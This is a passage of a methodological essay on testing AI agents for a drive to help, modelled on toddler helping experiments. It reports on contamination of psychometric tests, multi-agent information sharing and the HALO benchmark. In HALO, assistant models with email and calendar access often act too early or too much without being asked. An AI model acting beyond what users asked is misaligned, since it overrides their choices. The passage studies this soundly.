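Suppose the toddler data make a drop after rewards 90 per cent likely, no effect 9 per cent and a rise 1 per cent. An agent that certainly shows a drop then scores 0.90, and one that certainly shows no effect scores 0.09. For the disputed question of whether chimpanzees help more when a partner needs it, the probabilities might be 50 per cent for yes, 45 for no difference and 5 for the reverse. An agent that certainly helps would score 0.50, and one that is certainly indifferent 0.45. (I.e. the chimpanzee data could hardly tell them apart. These probabilities are invented.)

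Liu and colleagues applied this score to ten language models playing the participants in 12 published studies, and scored the size of the effects separately. The first score ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 across the models and four ways of describing the participants to them. The effect-size score never exceeded 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A model that reproduces the direction of a human effect may therefore still get its size badly wrong.

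Some of the original results do not provide a target for the agent. The 2007 experiment was too small to rule out a sizable effect of reward, so an agent should not fail for helping somewhat more when it is offered a cube. Where a test predicts no difference, researchers should decide in advance how small a difference counts as no difference, for example less than ten percentage points.

Experimenters can also compare the agent's errors with the toddlers'. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) describes age-graded tests that use error patterns as well as scores. When 14-month-olds failed to retrieve the spoon, some groped for it through the hole as the man had done. An agent that succeeded as often as they did but brought him random objects when it failed would not be much like them.

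### A thousand seeds are not a thousand children

Sanyal ran each condition with 64 random seeds, the numbers that start a program's sequence of random choices. Nothing in the task was random, so every seed gave the same result within a condition. He rightly treats these runs as a check on the program, not as a sample of 64 agents.

Even when the runs differ, they show only how much one design varies, while children differ in temperament, upbringing and much else. The formula for the effective sample size of chimpanzee groups applies here too. If half the variation in helping lies between designs, a thousand seeds of a single design count as about two independent agents. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), language models fell into selfish and altruistic types in a social dilemma, and the split remained stable across prompt wordings. More runs of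 one model would have revealed little about the other models.

A better sample would vary the strength of the drive, the speed of learning, the upbringing and the layout of the room, and count each combination as one individual. Researchers should also report the size of each difference, because with a thousand runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

### Building in the right answer

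A designer can make an agent pass the withdrawal test by adding a penalty for disappointment to its reward function. With the expectation term from the earlier example, the value of helping after five cubes is 0.5 − λ × 0.67, where λ now sets the size of the penalty for a missing cube. If λ is 0.28, the gridworld agent helps 53 per cent of the time on the first trial without cubes, exactly the toddlers' average. This match provides no evidence, because the designer chose λ to produce it.

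The simulation still gives predictions that tests with toddlers could prove wrong. With the same λ, the agent should help in 73 per cent of cases after two cubes and in 38 per cent after ten. In general, researchers should fix all the settings using some of the tests and judge the agent by the others. Because the undermining effect isn't a reliable sign of a drive to help, an agent shouldn't have to show it to pass as having one. The effect belongs in a separate test of how closely the agent resembles a toddler.

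### Same behaviour, different motive

A more basic objection is that an agent could behave like a toddler in all six tests and still have a different motive. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers argue from a model's performance to claims about the mind. For helping, the argument would be that agents with a drive to help behave a certain way, toddlers behave the same way, and so toddlers have the drive. This is a fallacy, because a different motive might produce the same behaviour.

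It isn't clear that the concepts apply to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments designed for humans assume an embodied subject with beliefs, desires and a continuous sense of self, and that language models have none of these in any obvious sense. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that stronger claims should require more evidence. Someone who uses a model to sort texts may need to show only that it is accurate and reliable, but someone who claims that it helps explain a mental mechanism also needs experimental controls and evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to.

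Researchers can also look inside the agent. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model gave away 49.1 per cent of its money on average when told to be generous and 22.1 per cent when told to be selfish. It also identified internal features involved in this difference and tested whether they influenced the model's choices. This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone, but because the features come from comparing two assigned roles, they may reflect playing a generous person rather than any motive the model has without instructions.

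The objection has less force against simple simulated agents, because the designer knows their reward functions. If a payment agent passes as easily as a success agent, the same result in toddlers shouldn't convince anyone that they have an innate drive to help. If only the success agent passes, the tests can identify a drive in such agents, but toddlers may differ from them in ways that matter.

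### Recognising that someone needs help

A gridworld makes it much too easy to see who needs help, because it contains one partner with one marker and almost nothing else. A toddler has to pick out the problem in a room full of people, noises and toys, and that may be the hardest part of helping.

Language models that work as personal assistants face something closer to the toddler's problem. In *ProactBench* (2026), a simulated user mentions an absent coordinator while asking for something else, and the model has to notice the risk to the schedule without being told that this is a test. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models access to simulated email, calendars and files in 400 everyday scenarios where nobody asked them for help. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and could accept a decision to do nothing.

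The models' most common mistake was helping too early or too much, which occurred in 61 per cent of the rejected responses. Qwen3.8-27B held back in fewer than 1 per cent of cases and never wrongly failed to act, yet the annotators accepted only 55 per cent of its responses. Gemini3.8-Flash held back in 30 per cent of cases and did best, with 73 per cent accepted. If the test had included no situations where help was unwanted, Qwen3.8-27B would have looked like the ideal helper.

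These results are evidence about judgement rather than motive, since developers train such models to be useful. They do suggest that the no-need test should include many situations besides the thrown marker. The partner might be resting, want to do the job alone, or already have a spare. Researchers could then train an agent on some of these situations and test it on the others.

### Agents that have read the studies

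A language model may have learned the results of the toddler experiments in training. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. On average, the models filled in the missing key word in 39 per cent of the questions, and they nearly always identified the trait a question was meant to measure. When told to aim for a particular score on each question, the best models missed it by about 0.1 points on average, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale. *GenPT* (2026) reports strong evidence that image-processing models were also trained on the pictures used in classic projective tests, in which people describe what they see.

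A language model has probably read about the helping experiments, because the marker and the clothespins appear in textbooks and news stories. Changing the details makes it harder to pass from memory. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that accuracy on a well-known knowledge test fell when the wording changed, most sharply in the subjects where the questions had leaked most. But a model that has read about a man reaching for a marker may recognise the same story about a robot and a screwdriver. The GO/NO-GO test is harder to pass from memory if the model has to discover what the switch does, but if it recognises the design, it could still guess how a kind participant should behave.

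Developers also typically train chat models with human feedback, rewarding the answers people prefer, which tend to be the helpful ones. Such a model is like a child whose parents have praised it millions of times for helping, so we can't use it to test whether it would help without that history. The gridworld agent is a much better subject for questions about innate drives because it has read nothing and its log shows exactly what it has been rewarded for.

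### What a failed test would mean

An agent that leaves the marker on the floor may lack the motive to return it, not recognise what the partner wants, or be unable to do the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) shows how to separate some of these causes. Ten copies of a language model each held information that the others needed. Sharing it carried no penalty, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers then automated the requests in one version, so that performance depended on whether the copies shared. In another, they automated the replies, so that performance depended on whether the copies could ask for what they needed and finish their tasks. The table gives the results for three of the eight models as percentages of the best possible performance.

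| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |

These models date from 2025, but the method is still useful. Gemini-2.5-Flash shared readily but did the rest of the task badly, while o3 could do the task but shared too little. Capable models that shared too little performed better when they received a small payment for sharing, much as a cube would motivate a payment agent.

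The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Yadav and colleagues count it among the models that withhold information, but when nothing was automated it sent about 95 pieces of information for every 100 requests. Its performance collapsed only when the system issued the requests. The test may have caused part of this collapse by sending o3-mini more automatic requests than it could handle.

For the gridworld agent, the simplest check is to offer it points for carrying the marker to the counter when no partner is there. If it still fails, the task is flawed or the agent lacks a skill, and the result isn't evidence about helping. The next check is to reward it for predicting which object the partner will use next. If it can't do this, the designer should work on goal recognition before changing the reward function.

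If the agent passes both checks and still doesn't help, its drive may be missing, or too weak to outweigh the effort of helping and the appeal of the toy. Moving the marker closer and taking away the toy would help to distinguish these. In Sanyal's multi-step task, agents with a drive rescued their partner when moving used little energy, but none did when it used a medium or high amount, however strong the drive. A designer who mistook this for a missing drive might strengthen the drive further. When moving used little energy, the strongest drive Sanyal tried did not make the agent help more often, but it sharply increased the energy the agent lost by helping.
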